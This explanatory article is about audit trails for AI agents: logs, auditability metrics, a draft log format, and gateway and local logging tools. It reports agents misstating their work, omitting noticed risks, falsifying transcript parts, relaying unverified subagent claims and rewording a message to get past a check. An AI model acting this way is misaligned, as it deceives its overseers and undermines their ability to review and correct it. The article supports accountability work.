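# Audit Trails for Autonomous AI Agents: Action Logs, Content Hashes and the Review of AI-Authored Public Contributions

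## What is an audit trail for an AI agent, and why keep one?

An audit trail for an AI agent is a time-ordered record of its actions that lets someone who did not watch the agent establish what it did, on whose behalf and on what grounds. Accountants and computer-security staff have long kept such records of human activity. The reason to keep them for AI agents is that an agent can now edit a wiki, submit code to a software project or post in a public forum without a person approving each step, so when something goes wrong, nobody may have seen it happen.

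Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. "Tamper-evident" means that a reader can detect later alterations, although the record does not prevent them. Their trail covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its approval for release and monitoring in use. An agent's trail covers a single run, perhaps a few minutes long, in much more detail, recording every action.

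### How an agent works, and what it leaves behind

An agent is built around a model, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as a function, y = LM_m(c), where m is the particular model, c is the context it receives (text, sometimes images or video) and y is its output. The function itself changes nothing in the world, so it can return the sentence "I have corrected the date" when the date has not changed.

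An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. The harness, which is the software around the model, makes this possible by passing the model context and carrying out its tool calls. A tool call is a piece of output, in an agreed format, that names an operation such as "search" or "save page" and supplies the inputs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes one turn of the loop in its documentation: the model produces output that includes tool calls, the software executes them, and the results go back to the model as new context. The run ends when the model produces output with no tool call in it.

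Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, adds two requirements to the loop and the tools. A harness must manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and it must contain at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience. Macedo motivates the control with the case of an agent that meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. The same case shows why an audit trail cannot consist of the model's own messages, which would repeat the false report.

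In an invented example, a volunteer tells an AI agent to check the opening dates of old bridges in wiki articles. One article gives 1887. The agent searches, finds a local-history page that gives 1889, changes the date in the article and cites the page. These steps are all ordinary, and each can leave a trace with more than one party.

| Step | What happens | Trace it can leave | Who may hold the trace |
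|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The volunteer writes the task and chooses the settings | Prompt, settings, model version | Volunteer; company hosting the agent |
| Model call | The model reads the article's text and asks for a search | Reasoning text, tool call | Harness; company serving the model |
| Search | The harness runs the query and returns the results | Query, list of results, time | Harness; search service |
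| Reading | The harness fetches the local-history page | Address, time, text of the page | Harness; the history site's server |
| Edit | The harness sends the new text to the wiki | Old and new text, citation, edit summary | Harness; the wiki's public page history |
| End | The model produces a closing message and no tool call | Closing message | Harness |

The transcript is the full text of the run, including prompts, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning. An action log is shorter, with one entry per action in chronological order. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. A rationale is the stated reason attached to a particular action, in this case the edit summary "opening date corrected per local-history source". The chain of thought and the rationale can differ, and a record may contain one without the other.

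The agent's developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and controls its settings, in this case the volunteer.

Current products already record much of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the operator's machine. The command-line version of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, keeps an event log with one start entry and one end entry for every call to the model, so anyone with the file can count the calls. GitHub's documentation also distinguishes the signal that the agent's loop has ended from the signal that the model has marked its task as done. Neither signal shows that the task was done correctly, so a reviewer has to check the actions and their results.

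A record is needed because the agent may not be able to explain its actions reliably afterwards. A model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and on a long run the harness summarises or drops older material to make room. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, therefore treats the session, an append-only log of everything that happened, as separate from the context window. After thirty more bridges, the text of the local-history page may well have left the agent's context, and its answer about why it chose 1889 would then be a guess or a reconstruction from a summary, but the log would still hold the page. In an earlier design, Anthropic kept the log, the harness and the working environment together in one container (a self-contained software environment), and when a container failed,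 the session was lost.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an e-mail and sends it on a person's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed information it should not have. Someone must find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

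They distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often conflate when they talk about "auditing AI". Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. A system can therefore be auditable even if nobody audits it, and an auditor can spend weeks on a system that lacks the necessary evidence without reaching a verdict.

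The paper derives its main claim from this, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The claim is close to a truism on the paper's own definitions, because it defines accountability as the ability to reach a verdict from evidence. It becomes substantive on the fuller notion used by Ojewale and colleagues, which requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. Consequences can arrive without a record. A wiki's administrators can block the account that changed the date while knowing nothing about the run behind it. But without a record they cannot judge whether the operator gave a careless instruction, the model misread a good source, or the source itself was wrong, and these call for different remedies. So auditability looks necessary for a fair judgment, if not for every sanction, and it is clearly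 not sufficient for either.

Nian and colleagues also assert that the three questions about the e-mail cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems, but their evidence is limited. They scanned six prominent open-source projects with their own tool and treated the 617 security findings as a proxy for missing audit evidence. They examined no commercial systems. Judging by the logs that Claude Code and Copilot write, an operator can now often say what happened. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether the action complied with policy and who was responsible for it.

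### Reviewing afterwards and watching live

Keeping a record for later review is different from monitoring an agent while it runs, and either can be done without the other. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a text-messaging application, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message immediately without keeping a copy, while a chat log saves every message but doesn't block any. At the time, some cloud companies already sold access to language models without logging inputs and outputs, on the condition that use was monitored live for abuse.

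Live monitoring has to decide immediately, so it can catch only problems that are recognisable immediately, such as a forbidden tool, a leaked password or an odd pattern of traffic. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, picked up unusual data leaving a test system during an agent evaluation in 2026, and staff contained the incident within an hour. By contrast, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the agency received no notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later, when it was too late to do anything but review the incident.

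Nearly any live monitor would miss a wrong date in a wiki article, because the edit is well formed, the wiki permits it, and it carries a citation. The error is found only when a person compares the article with the source, possibly years later. Systems that block dangerous actions also need records. Nian and colleagues point out that a blocked action still needs an explanation, and an action that a human approved needs a record of who approved it.

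### From security logs to agent logs

Operating systems logged sign-ins and file accesses long before AI agents existed, so that an administrator could trace a break-in to an account. An intruder with enough access could also rewrite the log, and researchers worked on making such changes detectable. Nian and colleagues name a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach on tamper-evident logging as the cryptographic foundation for protecting agent records. Machine learning documentation began instead with model cards and datasheets, which described a model or dataset at the time of its release. Because these are, as Ojewale and colleagues put it, snapshots at a point in time, they can't show the order of events in a run, however many are kept.

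Chan and colleagues extended logging to AI agents as a question of governance. Agents still failed at many simple tasks in early 2024, so the paper was written largely in anticipation of more capable ones. It examined live monitoring and two other measures.

One was the agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent is involved and, in stronger versions, which one. In a request to a website, it could be as simple as an extra header line. An "agent card" attached to the identifier could name the user, the developer and the agent's purpose. If the volunteer's agent had carried such an identifier, the wiki could have stored it with the edit.

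The other was the activity log, a record of certain inputs and outputs that investigators could use after an incident to attribute an action and trace its causes. The paper assigned logging to two parties. The deployer, the company that runs the system and serves it to users, can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The provider of a tool or website sees only the requests that reach its own service. The paper said the level of detail should depend on the risk of the activity.

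Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, and they described the objections themselves. If agents handle much of a person's affairs, a log of the agent is effectively a log of the person, which a government or deployer could use for surveillance. Someone who runs a downloadable model on private hardware also bypasses the deployer and its log.

Of the two measures, logging has since become an ordinary product feature, mostly for reasons other than governance. The log file that Claude Code writes lets its operator rewind, resume or branch a session. An outsider with a complaint can see the file only if the operator shares it.

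### Why public contributions are a special case

A hypothetical scenario from Ojewale and colleagues offers a comparison with the volunteer's agent. A bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank opens an internal review. The review is slow because the records it needs are scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and e-mail threads. But most of them belong to the bank, which can order its staff to produce them.

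A wiki community has no such power over the operator of an agent. Its volunteers have to find and undo a bad edit, and readers who believe it are misled, though neither group chose to run the agent. The page history shows them the old text, the new text, the account and the time, but not the instruction the agent was given, the search it ran or the page it read.

In May 2026, RubyGems, the public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language, paused new sign-ups after an attack involving hundreds of packages. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later tied the packages to OpenAI agents, but had to infer this from the letters "oai" in package names and from code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. In the meantime, the pause shut out would-be contributors who had no connection to the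 agents.

A reviewer who comes upon the changed bridge date would want to ask six things.

- What did the agent do? The page history shows 1887 becoming 1889. It does not show whether the same run changed forty other articles, or tried an edit that failed.
- Whose agent was it? An account name may lead to an operator, or to nobody.
- On what instruction did it act? "Check the opening dates" and "make the dates agree with this website" could produce the same edit.
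- Why did it make this change? The edit summary offers a rationale, which may or may not match the reasoning that came before the edit.
- From which source did it take the date? The citation gives an address, but the page at that address may have changed since, or may never have contained the date.
- Can the reviewer trust the record? If the operator supplies a transcript, the operator has also had every opportunity to edit it.

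Infosecurity Magazine's similar list for corporate security teams puts more weight on what the agent was permitted to do at the time and whether anyone could have stopped it. Nian and colleagues turn their own questions into five formal conditions on a record, and they regard its integrity as the foundation for the others. In the bridge example, the operator could quietly rewrite the transcript so that it contained full but false answers to the first five questions.

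## What must a record contain for an action to be reviewed?

A reviewer needs a record from which to reach a verdict, so one way to settle what the record must contain is to write down the parts of a verdict and work backwards. Nian and colleagues do this. They write the verdict of an audit as a tuple, an ordered list of five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under review, c is the context in which the agent took it, and ν (nu) is the finding, "comply" or "violate", under a stated rule π. The responsible person or component, or a chain of them, is r, and σ is whatever protects the record from undetected alteration. For the bridge edit, a complete verdict might be that the agent changed 1887 to 1889 (s), on its second attempt, after the wiki's spam filter had rejected the first (c), and that this broke a rule requiring prior approval for edits (ν). The volunteer who instructed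 the agent would be responsible (r), and a digital signature would protect the log (σ).

Each item depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties the five dimensions of auditability and give metrics for each.

| Dimension | Item | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
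| Lifecycle coverage | c | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record |
| Policy checkability | ν | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
| Responsibility attribution | r | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures |

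### Actions and their context

The relevant actions are those a rule could apply to, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handing a task to another agent. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the fraction of these actions that appear in the record. A log can have a high ACR and still be nearly useless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent queries a database, and the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned.

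A further metric, record fidelity (RF), detects this. For each logged action, it calculates the share of the fields a reviewer would need to reconstruct the action that the record preserves. It then averages these shares across all logged actions. Suppose the volunteer's agent performs a search, a page fetch and an edit, and a reviewer needs four fields for each: the tool, its inputs, its result and the time. A log with only tool names and times scores ACR = 3/3 = 1 but RF = 2/4 = 0.5. The reviewer can tell that the agent saved a page at 09:14, but not which page or what changed.

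Full entries can still mislead if the log omits what happened between them. For example, the log of the company agent that disclosed customer information by e-mail might include the full customer query and the full e-mail, but not show that a policy check had blocked an earlier e-mail, that the agent retried with modified content, and that a person approved the retry. The reviewer then could not tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent reworded a message to get it past the check.

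Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) is the fraction of lifecycle phases that the record shows, and gap burden (GB) is the total length of the missing phases. A log that covers 90 per cent of the phases can have a small or large gap burden, because the missing phases may contain one step or a thousand.

The denominators of all these fractions come from what actually happened in the run, but an auditor who has only the log cannot count the actions it omits. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for LPC, which cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. The metrics therefore seem best suited to testing a logging system on runs where the tester already knows what happened. In a real dispute, the reviewer needs a second record to compare with the log. For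 a wiki edit, the public page history can partly serve as that record.

### When nobody can decide whether an action complied

Policy checkability concerns structural rules, which are rules a machine can check against recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A check returns comply, violate, or ⊥, meaning "undecidable from this record".

Proposition 1 of the paper gives a condition for the third outcome. In words, if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, then nobody can decide compliance from the record, however many events it holds. In symbols, let L be the record and F_π the set of fields that rule π requires. Let S_π be the steps whose entries could help to decide the rule, and let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from L. Then, provided S_π is not empty:

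If there is an f ∈ F_π such that f ∉ F̂(s; L) for every s ∈ S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

An auditor can decide the rule only if every field in F_π appears somewhere among the relevant entries, so F_π must lie inside the union of the sets F̂(s; L). If a field in F_π is missing from all of those sets, the auditor cannot decide the rule.

Suppose the wiki has the rule "no edit without prior approval". Then F_π contains the article, the time of the edit, the approver and the time of the approval. The agent's log records the article, the time of the edit, the tool and its result, but has no field for approval, so the outcome is ⊥ even after forty thousand edits. The log would be the same whether the volunteer approved every change by e-mail or approved none of them.

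An approver field helps even when nobody approved the edit. If the logging software must enter either a name or "none", "none" beside a saved edit establishes a violation, as long as the entry is true.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It matters in practice because designers choose a log's fields before anyone knows which rule will be in dispute, and later analysis cannot recover a missing field if its contents left no trace elsewhere.

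The proposition is slightly too strong for compound rules. If a rule requires every edit to have both prior approval and a citation, an edit with no citation breaks it whether or not anyone approved it. A reviewer can therefore reach "violate" without the approval field, but the result under the proposition is ⊥. Splitting the rule into one for approval and one for citations removes the problem.

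The metric for this dimension is the share of decidable rules. Suppose the volunteer's agent must edit only listed articles, cite a source, wait a minute between edits and obtain approval. A log without an approval field might let a reviewer decide three of these four rules, for a score of 0.75. The score weights every rule equally, even though the undecidable rule may be the only one that matters.

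A more serious limit is the restriction to structural rules. "The cited page must support the new date" is not structural, because checking it requires someone to read and understand the page. Nian and colleagues give a comparable rule, that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, and list handling such rules as an open problem. For a wiki, this restriction leaves out what is probably the most common question about an edit, which is whether the source supports the claim. A log can preserve the page for a person to read and let a machine confirm that the agent cited something, but comparing the page with the claim still takes judgment.

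### Who was responsible, and whether the evidence holds

Responsibility in an agent system is often spread along a chain in which a user instructs an agent, the agent loads a skill (a packaged extension, often written by a third party), the skill calls a tool, and the tool contacts an outside service. In the paper's example, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which invokes a skill that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's request or the fact that the agent chose the skill during the run. Attribution completeness (AC) counts only whole chains, so this action scores zero even though the log correctly identifies which agent made the call. The bridge edit has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the page history records an account name but not the volunteer behind it.

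A reviewer may be able to recover part of the chain later from the text that the agents produced. Nian and colleagues report tests of their own method, which plants faint statistical signals in each agent's choice of words so that someone with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it assigned about 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the right agent. When the testers removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, though the methods they compared it with reached 4.2 per cent at best. The signals must be in the text from the start, so this method too requires preparation before the incident. It also does not identify the person who gave the instruction.

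A record can appear to meet every other requirement and still lack evidence integrity. If the log is an ordinary database table, its administrator can change the approval field from "none" to a name after a complaint, even if the log has full entries, all phases and complete chains. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures.

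Under this framework, a run is auditable when seven of the metrics meet thresholds that suit the deployment. The framework includes no guidance on setting those thresholds, so an operator could set them low enough to call almost any log sufficient. There is also no formal proof that its five dimensions are enough. The argument for them is that each can fail while the others hold, and that the obvious candidates for a sixth either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how an operator may collect evidence. The framework is more convincing as a list of ways a record can fail than as a test of whether a record is sufficient.

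### One record, written out

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for the entries. It is an internet draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire within six months unless their authors renew them. When the first version appeared in March, the IETF's page listed it as an individual's document with no IETF stream assigned. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, has twelve mandatory fields. An entry for the bridge edit could look as follows, with invented values and each hash shortened from 64 characters to 16.

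| Field | Entry for the edit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | 3f0c8a52-6d1e-4b7a-9c35-2e8f41d07b96 | Unique identifier of this entry |
| `timestamp` | 2026-10-02T09:14:31.208Z | Time of the event |
| `agent_id` | urn:agent:bridge-checker.example | The agent that acted |
| `agent_version` | 1.4.0 | Version of the agent's software |
| `session_id` | b81d5e07-94c2-4f3a-8e6b-70a9c1d2f453 | The run to which the entry belongs |
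| `action_type` | tool_call | One of seven kinds of event |
| `action_detail` | tool_name: save_page; parameters_hash: 5c1e07ab93d2f648 | The tool, and a hash of the inputs it received |
| `outcome` | success | The wiki accepted the edit |
| `trust_level` | L0 | The agent has no cryptographic identity |
| `record_phase` | post_execution | The entry dates from after the edit |
| `parent_record_id` | c46a19be-05d7-4e82-a1f9-6b3d508e7c24 | The entry before this one |
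| `prev_hash` | 91b7e4d20c5fa836 | Hash of the entry before this one |
| `model_id` (optional) | example-model-2026-08 | The model behind the agent |
| `input_hash` (optional) | e20d6b7f1494ac35 | Hash of what the agent received for this action |

The entry does not contain the years 1887 and 1889 or the name of the article. To protect personal data, Sharif allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log, not the raw data. An operator who wants the originals must keep them in a separate system and link them through `record_id`. The entry alone therefore counts fully towards action coverage but does poorly on fidelity. If somebody produces the exact inputs, the hash can confirm that they are the ones the agent sent, but the inputs cannot be recovered from the hash. In this case the page history has the changed text, but not the volunteer's instruction or the pages the agent read.

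None of the mandatory fields identifies the person who started the agent or records an approval. The nearest optional field, `human_override`, applies when a person has intervened in an action, and its absence could mean that nobody intervened or that the logging software doesn't use the field. The format also has a "decision" entry, which an operator can write before an action and link to from the later entry, but Sharif defines it as a record of a decision the agent made autonomously. In the draft's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500 after a decision entry of type "approve", with a stated confidence of 0.97 and no person involved. A log can therefore meet every requirement of the format without letting a reviewer determine whether the agent followed the rule "no edit without prior approval". The wiki or the operator would have to add an approval field to `action_detail`, which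 the format permits, and require it in every entry.

The field `record_phase` is new in version 01. The March version allowed an operator to write every entry after the event, although such a log gives no evidence that a check ever stopped an action. Sharif now requires that an entry for a denied decision exist before the action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an entry must also exist before any action that changes something outside the agent. An agent that corrects dates in a wiki would presumably fall outside that class, so a single entry after the edit would be enough.

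### Plans, sources and the history of the model

Even a perfect action log leaves out what the agent considered but did not do. Suppose the search for the bridge returned two pages, the local-history page with 1889 and a county archive's page with 1887, and the agent at first planned to leave the article alone. The log would show a search, a fetch and an edit, and the edit would look well founded. A reviewer who could also see the abandoned plan would know that the agent had found contrary evidence.

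There is therefore a good case for logging how the agent broke its task into goals, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced each decision. The harness can save a rejected plan if the model wrote one down, though the recorded reasoning may not be truthful. Influence is harder to capture. The harness can record that the archive's page was in the model's context before the edit, but this shows only that the page could have affected the decision. Nian and colleagues note the same gap in existing traces, which show what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reviewer has to infer the connections.

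Sharif's format allows for some of this, but in little detail. A decision entry can carry a hash of the agent's reasoning and a count of the alternatives it considered. In the bridge case, the count might be 2, so the reviewer would learn that there had been another option but not what it was.

The record of a run also does not show how the agent came to have the model, prompt and tools it started with. Ojewale and colleagues propose a trail for a model's whole life that includes this history. They treat prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned items, so every change has an author and a date. Approvals and waivers are separate entries that give the reasons for them and the limits of what they permit.

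Such a trail typically records events like the start of a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) or the completion of a deployment. It would not include the bridge edit. But if the agent began to misread dates in hundreds of articles after an update, a log of its edits would show when the errors began, and the trail of Ojewale and colleagues could show who approved the update and based on which test results. The volunteer would probably hold the log and the developer most of the trail. A reviewer could link the two by the model's version, which is an optional field in Sharif's format.

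### Do existing agents keep such records?

Nian and colleagues argue that public agent projects mostly do not, and their main evidence is a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench, CodeAct and Generative Agents. The scanner, Agent Audit, examines code without running it. Of its 617 security findings, it rated 269 (44 per cent) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

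The paper describes these as security measurements and "not direct auditability metrics". It links the two through the premise that security is a prerequisite for auditability, and gives two illustrations. The first is that a system whose agents do not authenticate each other cannot support attribution. This is persuasive, since an entry that names Agent A proves little if any program can pose as Agent A. The second is that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of actions. This seems much weaker, although it concerns the largest group of findings. Unchecked input makes an action dangerous, but the action can still be recorded. For example, a harness could run any command the model writes and save each command and its result on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. A scanner would rightly flag this harness, but a reviewer could still reconstruct everything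 the agent did. The flaw damages the evidence only if a command can also reach the log, and the count of 617 does not distinguish between those cases.

It is also unclear how many of the findings are real. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because it had flagged plugin privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose. The rate may be different for the six projects, but this result suggests that a raw count can overstate the number of defects. The papers that introduced five of the six projects date from 2023 and 2024, so those projects may not be typical of the agents that people run in late 2026.

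A project can work hard on security without keeping good records. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found security or authentication code in 104 of its 200 files, but lists a structured audit trail of the agent's actions as absent. Logging statements appear in 68 files, but they bypass the framework's interface for reporting structured events. Code for human approval appears in 17 files, only one of which is in the module meant for it.

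This result comes from one framework, and a search for words such as "auth" and "deny" shows that a project pays attention to security, not that it is secure. Yu also has some interest in finding audit trails missing, because the same paper proposes a design for them. Still, the result fits Nian and colleagues' conclusion that public agent code tends to lack audit evidence. It counts against their way of reaching that conclusion, because this project lacks the record despite having a great deal of security code. A direct test would give an agent tasks in which the tester knows every action it takes, and then compute coverage and fidelity from its log. Nian and colleagues define both metrics but report neither for any of the six projects.

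## Who should write the log?

A complete log entry is of little use if the party that wrote it did not observe the action, or had a reason and a chance to falsify the entry. The agent, the harness (or a separate layer between the model and its tools) and the wiki could each record the bridge edit.

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whatever is in the model's context, including any reasoning behind the edit | Material that has left the context; results that the model misread | The agent; anyone who controls the machine that stores the log |
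| Harness, or a layer between model and tools | Each tool call that passes through it, with inputs, result and time | Calls that take another route; what a script does once it is running | The operator; the agent too, if its tools can reach the log |
| Site acted on | Each request that arrives, and the change that the site saved | The instruction, the reasoning, pages read elsewhere, edits on other sites | The site's administrators |

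### The agent's own account

Suppose the volunteer asks the agent to keep a list of its edits. The model writes every entry, so the list is testimony, and it is accurate only if the model has kept track of what it did and reports it correctly. The harness copies each call into its own log as it carries it out. If the model misreports an edit, the error appears in the model's list but not in the harness's log, so a record captured outside the agent's reach is closer to evidence.

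*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares claims in coding agents' self-reports with logs of the same sessions and shows how far the two can diverge. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push. Neither agent was necessarily being deceptive, since a model can lose track of a long run or mistake a plan for a completed step.

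Agents also sometimes leave out risks they have noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file shared its name with a genuine software module, so that a program could load the wrong one and run hidden code. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports, so in at least 33 trials an agent noticed a risk and left it out of its report. Some of the reports that did mention the problem falsely denied that the code had run. The researchers could tell because they kept file-system logs independent of the agent.

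It is hard to say how often agents misreport their own actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, counted 679 cases (10.3 per cent) in which an agent misstated what it had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misalignment episodes. Both figures are shares of failures, so neither measures how often agents' reports are false overall. *Quantifying Overclaiming* also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has delegated work to) without verifying them.

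*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) adopts advice from earlier research to tie status reports to records of the commands, file changes and checks of the resulting state. A reviewer still needs the agent's account, because no other recorder has access to any reasons for the edit. But the reviewer should use a different source to check whether the edit took place.

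### Recording at the tool call

The harness is outside the model, but the agent can sometimes change the harness's log. Claude Code, for instance, keeps its session file on the operator's machine, where the agent may also have permission to run commands. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. A transcript is therefore independent evidence only to the extent that the agent could not change it.

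One remedy is to give the recording to a separate service. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe such a service in *AEGIS* and call it a firewall for agents. Software in the agent's program intercepts each tool call, sends it to a gateway and waits for a decision. The gateway extracts the text from the call's inputs, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and checks it against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to decide. Each record carries a digital signature and a hash of the record before it.

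Because the gateway receives each call before it runs, it can record calls that never ran. If the volunteer required approval for every edit, the log would contain the agent's request, the volunteer's answer and the result as separate events. The company's e-mail log in Nian and colleagues' example lacked this context.

Nian and colleagues cite the system's speed as evidence that such records are practical. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the system added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was under 14.7 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1 per cent of even a fast response, which makes it a weak reason for an operator to refuse to keep a log.

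The evidence has some weaknesses. Two of the three people who built Aegis also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, which acknowledges that its evidence comes from its authors' own tools. Yuan and colleagues measured a local deployment, and a gateway on a distant server would add network time. The steps they list as measured include extraction, the round trip to the gateway, classification and the policy check, but not signing or storing the record, so the figure may leave out some of the time that a signed and chained log adds.

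Other systems suggest that the recording itself adds little delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds per call for a hash-chained audit record, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Aegis median. That system first writes to a temporary buffer of about 30,000 records and moves the oldest to storage when the buffer fills, so a crash could presumably destroy recent entries. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a similar control layer that logs every tool call. In Microsoft's own tests, the policy check took under a millisecond. The three figures measure different things on different machines, but they all suggest that the delay is small compared with the time it takes to run the model.

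The gap in coverage is a more serious problem than the delay. Aegis does not protect against calls that bypass the software it has instrumented. If the volunteer's agent writes a short script and runs it, the gateway may record one call, "run this script", while the script makes three edits. The log would be accurate about the call but have no separate entry for any of the edits. A reviewer could recover them only if the log preserved the script and the script did the same thing every time it ran.

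The operator also usually runs the layer. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and the gateway as trusted, which suits a company that wants protection from its own agent. But the wiki's editors are as unsure about the volunteer as they are about the agent. If the volunteer controls both the gateway and the signing key, a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the record, and the volunteer could have changed the record before signing it.

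### A record on the user's own machine

A volunteer who runs an agent on a home computer may have no company keeping a log. Chan and colleagues saw that people could avoid a deployer's records this way. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware.

Zhang's program, PunkGo, is meant to provide that record. The agent submits each action as one of four types: observe, create, mutate (change something that exists) or execute. PunkGo checks whether the agent has permission for that type of action on that target, and deducts from a budget that limits how much the agent can do. It then appends an entry to the log and gives the agent a receipt with the entry's number and hash. The user can require approval for certain actions, in which case PunkGo logs the request and then the outcome.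 Only PunkGo may add entries, so they are all in a single order.

The design rests on five guarantees, and Zhang tested each with a small script.

| Guarantee | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change or remove old entries unnoticed | Change the third of five entries directly in the database | The check on that entry failed, as it should |
| Every permitted action within budget gets an entry | Submit 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions | 15 entries, five refusals |
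| A short summary value matches the whole log | Check ten entries against it with a separate verifier | All ten passed |
| No agent acts outside its permissions | Try seven combinations of agent, action and target | All seven came out as expected |
| No agent exceeds its budget | Make changes costing 15 each from a budget of 100 | Six succeeded; PunkGo refused the seventh |

Median times ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer, with a throughput of about 400 actions per second, which is ample for one person's agent. The tests show that the mechanisms work in the cases Zhang chose, but each test involves only a handful of actions, and the accompanying proof sketches have not been machine-checked. The tests and sketches are therefore not enough to support the conclusion that "all five invariants hold".

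The second guarantee, which Zhang calls completeness, covers only actions that the agent submits. The agent, not PunkGo, runs each command and then reports the inputs, the output and whether the command succeeded. PunkGo checks the report's format, but not that the command ran or that the hashes in the report correspond to any real content. Zhang acknowledges this and compares it to the public logs of website certificates, which record that an authority issued a certificate but don't verify its contents. For these actions, the log is again only the agent's testimony, although nobody can quietly revise it later. It would be stronger evidence if the harness submitted the reports and the agent could not.

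PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of the log. A reviewer would want to know if an agent had tried five times to write to a protected folder. Zhang argues that every attempt uses up budget, so an agent cannot probe its limits indefinitely. But in the paper's description, PunkGo checks permissions before it calculates how much budget an action uses, so it is unclear how much a refused attempt would use. The paper mentions logging refusals as an optional extension, which seems better for an audit.

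PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the machine's owner. Someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new log that passes every check. The volunteer can therefore use the log to find out what the agent submitted, but the wiki's editors would have to trust the volunteer. Zhang proposes reducing this dependence by using protected hardware or publishing the log's summary value elsewhere, but leaves both for later work.

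### What the site can attest

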